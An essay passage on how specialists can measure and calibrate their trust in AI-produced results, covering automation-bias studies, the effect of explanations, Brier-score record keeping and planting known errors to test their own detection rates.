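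A maintainer who can't decide whether a bug report is right can sometimes add the missing check anyway. If the check is harmless and takes one line, adding it may take less work than settling the question. A chemist can make a gram of a new compound before ordering enough reagents for a kilogram.

Engineers have long planned for programs that might be wrong. Knight and Leveson describe the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310, which used two programs and disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. The crew could then land safely using backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red when two programs gave different outputs. Neither fallback is triggered if both programs produce the same error. The flaps stay connected and the signal can stay green, so the crew or the signaller also needs a way to intervene when the outputs agree.

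## Testing whether one's own trust is calibrated

Many of the numbers in these calculations are the specialist's own guesses. A mathematician may put the chance that a formal statement is wrong at 1%, when 10% of the statements she has read that carefully turn out to be wrong. Nobody can discover this from a single result, because calibration is a property of many judgments. The specialist needs a record of her own judgments and how they turned out, and experiments on people using AI advice suggest what she may find.

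### Over-reliance and under-reliance

People misjudge AI results in two directions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice:

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts | Correct | Over-reliance |
| The person rejects | Under-reliance | Correct |

Studies need to count how often experts accept right answers, reject right answers, accept wrong answers and reject wrong answers, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does, because experts with the same overall accuracy can make different mistakes. Suppose an AI system answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. One expert accepts every answer, and so gets 80 right and over-relies on the AI 20 times. Another accepts 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, and so also gets 80 right, but over-relies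 10 times and under-relies 10 times. The first expert needs to be more suspicious, while the second needs to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

A common method is to ask people for an answer, show them the AI's, and count how often they switch, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). The researchers must also know the right answers to tell whether switching was a mistake. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), question-answering teams missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer, and wrong advice misled them on 1.7% of the questions they had first answered correctly. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team missed 64.5% of its chances to correct that answer.

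### Earlier experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

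Two tasks from one of those experiments show the pattern:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. This is discouraging for a specialist assessing a result they couldn't have produced, because their situation is more like the study's task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where the AI outperformed people, than its task of classifying birds, where people outperformed the AI.

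In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms (*Automation Bias in Mammography*). Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
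| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the second kind wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that the AI was simulated, so the figures show how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than how they perform with a real product.

A smaller study of brain scans found a stronger benefit from experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers saw some scans on which an AI had marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it.

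Experts can also make too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians with access achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

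*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, experts tended to under-rely on AI advice and novices to over-rely on it. An expert can reasonably start by guessing that they under-rely, but the mammography results show that they can't assume it.

### Recent studies of specialists

The 2026 studies of specialists are more relevant to judging AI research, but most are small. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a research paper about an AI system's work on proteins. Eight people had an hour each to find them. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the system's full records and an AI auditor that could search them. The first group found only one planted error in total, an average of 0.25 per person, while the second group averaged 3.5 per person.

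The difference is large, but the test favoured the auditor because the planted errors were misreports of what was in the code or the records, which the auditor could look up. The auditor might help much less with a mistaken assumption that the paper and the records share. The first group's result should still caution anyone who plans to check an AI-written paper in an hour by reading it alongside its code.

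Programmers seem more suspicious of AI work than of human work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation once it had passed its automated checks. For changes meant to tidy code without altering what it does, 146 respondents were less willing if an AI had written the change, and 21 were more willing. Asking for more explanation of the AI's changes is under-reliance only if they are as good as the human ones, which the survey did not test.

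Research on AI proofs often uses human verdicts as the answer key, so it cannot test whether those verdicts are right. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), an AI judge voted eight times on each proof, and human annotators rejected 8.7% of the proofs that passed all eight votes. The study counts these as the AI's mistakes, but some may have been the annotators'. The human judges behind *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) marked fewer than 3% of AI-written proofs as uncertain, which shows that they were confident but not that they were right. A better experiment would have mathematicians judge AI proofs that somebody later formalised or refuted, and compare their verdicts with those outcomes.

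### Whether explanations, confidence or longer reading help

Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that neither explanations nor the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. As in 2024, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

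Explanations can make people more accurate without helping them notice the AI's mistakes. If an AI is usually right, anything that persuades people to follow it will raise their accuracy. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations increased reliance whether or not the AI was right.

The form of the explanation may matter. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, with GPT-4's help or without it:

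| What radiologists saw | Gain over no AI | How often GPT-4 was right |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points, not significant | 75% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood | 2.5 points, not significant | 65% for the first on the list |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% |

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw the ranked list followed its first suggestion 80% of the time. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning followed the wrong diagnosis 30% of the time, about the same as those who saw hardly any explanation. The reasoning didn't make wrong answers more persuasive. But part of its advantage may have come from better answers, since the researchers found no significant benefit from the reasoning on cases where every version of GPT-4's advice was right or every version was wrong.

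Showing people evidence without a verdict is more promising. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid online raters to check sentences written by an AI. When raters saw a second AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. Seeing only the search results and quotations the second AI had found helped them when it was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

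The checking AI's confidence was still useful for dividing the work between the AI and human raters. The AI was right about 87.7% of all the sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters were right about 71.3% and the AI about 60.5%. Having the raters judge those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing them the evidence raised it to 91.3%. These raters were not specialists, and the benefit of the evidence disappeared as they gained practice.

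Greater trust in an AI doesn't show that an expert is judging its results better. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) found that 34 programmers trusted an AI reviewer most when it gave the fullest explanations but agreed with it most often when it gave shorter ones. The study measured agreement, not correctness, so it doesn't show which group decided better.

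Little direct evidence shows whether reading for longer helps. The fuller explanations in Gao and colleagues' study didn't significantly change how long people took. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning shrank to 4.6 points after adjustment for decision time and text length, so extra time may have contributed. Working on the problem before seeing the AI's answer has better support. It reduced over-reliance in experiments cited by *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, though it took more effort.

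### Keeping and scoring a record

None of these averages tells a particular specialist whether their own 90% is too high. To find out, they can keep a record:

1. Write the claim so that somebody else could tell whether it turned out right. "The main theorem is true" will do, but "the paper is good" won't.
2. Write down a probability and the date before the outcome is known, and if possible before hearing what anyone else thinks.
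3. Note which AI system produced the result, which checks it has passed, and what would settle the question.
4. When something settles it, record the outcome and the evidence, such as a Lean proof or a repeat in another laboratory.
5. Score the record once it contains 20 or more outcomes.

The evidence behind a verdict matters because the verdict may change. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) argues that human reviewers' judgments, like the proofs they assess, must stay open to revision. If a colleague's opinion settled an entry and a formal proof later contradicts that opinion, the specialist should correct the score.

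The usual score is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 for a result that stands and 0 for one that falls, then

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect record scores 0, and a specialist who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Consider 20 results held at 90%, of which 14 stand. Each of the 14 adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each of the six that fall adds (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. The score is

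(14 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81) / 20 = 5.00 / 20 = 0.25

Other probabilities for the same 20 results would have scored as follows:

| Probabilities | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 90% for all 20 | 0.25 |
| 50% for all 20 | 0.25 |
| 70% for all 20 | 0.21 |
| 90% for ten, of which nine stand, and 50% for ten, of which five stand | 0.17 |

This specialist would have scored just as well by giving every result a 50% chance of being right. Saying 70% throughout would have been perfectly calibrated and scored better. The estimates in the last row are also calibrated, and score better still because they are higher for the safer results than for the doubtful ones.

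Bad luck is an unlikely explanation if only 14 of 20 results given a 90% chance of being right hold up. If each really had that chance, six or more would fail only about 1% of the time. If 16 had held up, luck would be quite plausible, since four or more would fail about 13% of the time. Twenty results are too few for a precise correction, because 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The specialist should lower the next 90% estimate to something like 70% or 75% and keep recording outcomes.

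Grouping the entries by stated confidence also helps. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) did this for lay people judging whether images were real or AI-generated. On a seven-point confidence scale, they were right about 30% of the time when they answered 2 and 82% when they answered 7. Their confidence was informative, but anyone who meant "certain" by 7 was overconfident.

A personal record can't test very high confidence. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 of the results they hold with 99.9% confidence are wrong, a mathematician would need about 3,000 outcomes with no failures. For theorems that Lean has accepted, the checking software's record is a much better guide than the mathematician's own.

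### Planting known errors

A specialist who has found no errors in 50 AI proofs may have read 50 correct proofs or missed several mistakes. Planted errors can distinguish these cases, just as they can measure how much an AI reviewer misses. A colleague slips results known to be wrong into the specialist's normal work, keeps a list of them, and reveals which they are before anyone relies on them. A mathematician might get a proof with a necessary condition removed, and a chemist might get a diffraction pattern from a known mixture labelled as a new compound.

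If the specialist catches 15 of 20 planted errors, their detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%. This rate is the *d* in the rule for clean reports.

The correct results in the mix should include some that are likely to look suspicious, such as clumsy proofs that Lean has accepted, so that nobody can score well by rejecting everything. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) reports that in a test of AI reviewers on computer chip designs, GPT-4.1, an old model, missed only 1.8% of the faulty designs but rejected 58.8% of the correct ones.

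Planted errors are often easier to find than real ones. Mahmud tested 12 AI models on both kinds in the same 42 designs. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs in AI-written code, but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug typically changes one visible symbol, while a real one sits in code that an AI wrote to look right. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found a similar gap in a system that answers questions from databases. Checks that used an AI judge stopped 70–90% of planted errors, depending on the kind of error, but the system as a whole stopped only 43.7% of the model's real wrong answers.

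Nobody has shown that the ratio in Mahmud's test holds for human referees. If it did, a referee who missed 10% of planted errors would miss about 31% of real ones, and a report of no errors would divide the odds of error by about 3 instead of 10.

Carelessly planted errors make the problem worse. In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026), the first version of the test added sentences that named the flaw in the words the detector searched for, and the detector caught all of them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) found that a first set of errors planted in psychology papers was too easy for AI reviewers. A harder set of 100 included deletions as well as false statements. The best system caught 71, and the seven errors that every system missed were all deletions.

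A detection rate therefore depends on how subtle the errors are. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors at several levels of severity, and almost every system caught more of the blatant ones. Very subtle planted errors could even be harder to find than typical real ones. Litvak doesn't know how closely the 100 resemble the mistakes in real papers.

Using real mistakes avoids this uncertainty. Some of the proofs OpenAI released in October 2026 needed repairs. A colleague could mix the original versions of those proofs with sound ones from the same release and give them to a mathematician who hasn't followed the story. Even these errors are probably easier to find than average, since somebody has already found them.

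### When outcomes come late or never

Some results take years to settle, and those that settle early aren't typical, because people check famous theorems and cheap recipes first. Suppose a specialist gave each of 20 results a 90% chance of being correct, and 11 have since been confirmed, one has been refuted and eight are still open. The specialist's confidence looks well calibrated on the settled results, with 11 out of 12 correct. But the final figure could be anywhere from 11 to 19 out of 20, or 55% to 95%, so the specialist should report the open cases along with the score.

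Experts are even less likely to learn whether a result they rejected was correct. A maintainer who closes a bug report usually doesn't find out whether the bug was real, so the record shows when they trusted the AI too much but not when they trusted it too little. Maintainers can correct for this by thoroughly investigating a random sample of the reports they closed. If a maintainer has closed 200 reports and finds that two in a random sample of 20 described real faults, then about 20 of the 200 were probably real. Because the sample is small, the true number could be as low as three or as high as about 60.

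Random sampling also works for theorems and compounds. Each year, a mathematics department could pay to have ten AI proofs that its members have accepted formalised, choosing them at random so that easy or famous results don't dominate.

Specialists can also forecast something that will be settled sooner, such as whether anyone will report a fatal error in the paper by next June. They should score that forecast only as a prediction of whether an error will be reported, not of whether the proof is correct. If nobody reads a wrong theorem, nobody will report the error, and someone good at predicting what readers will notice may still be bad at judging proofs.

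Some claims will never have an outcome to check against, such as the claim that one research plan is better than another when only one gets funded. A panel that doesn't know who or what wrote the plans can judge between them, but scoring a specialist's trust against the panel's verdict measures only agreement with the panel. The specialist's record on theorems or compounds is also weak evidence here, since people can be well calibrated in one kind of judgment and overconfident in another.
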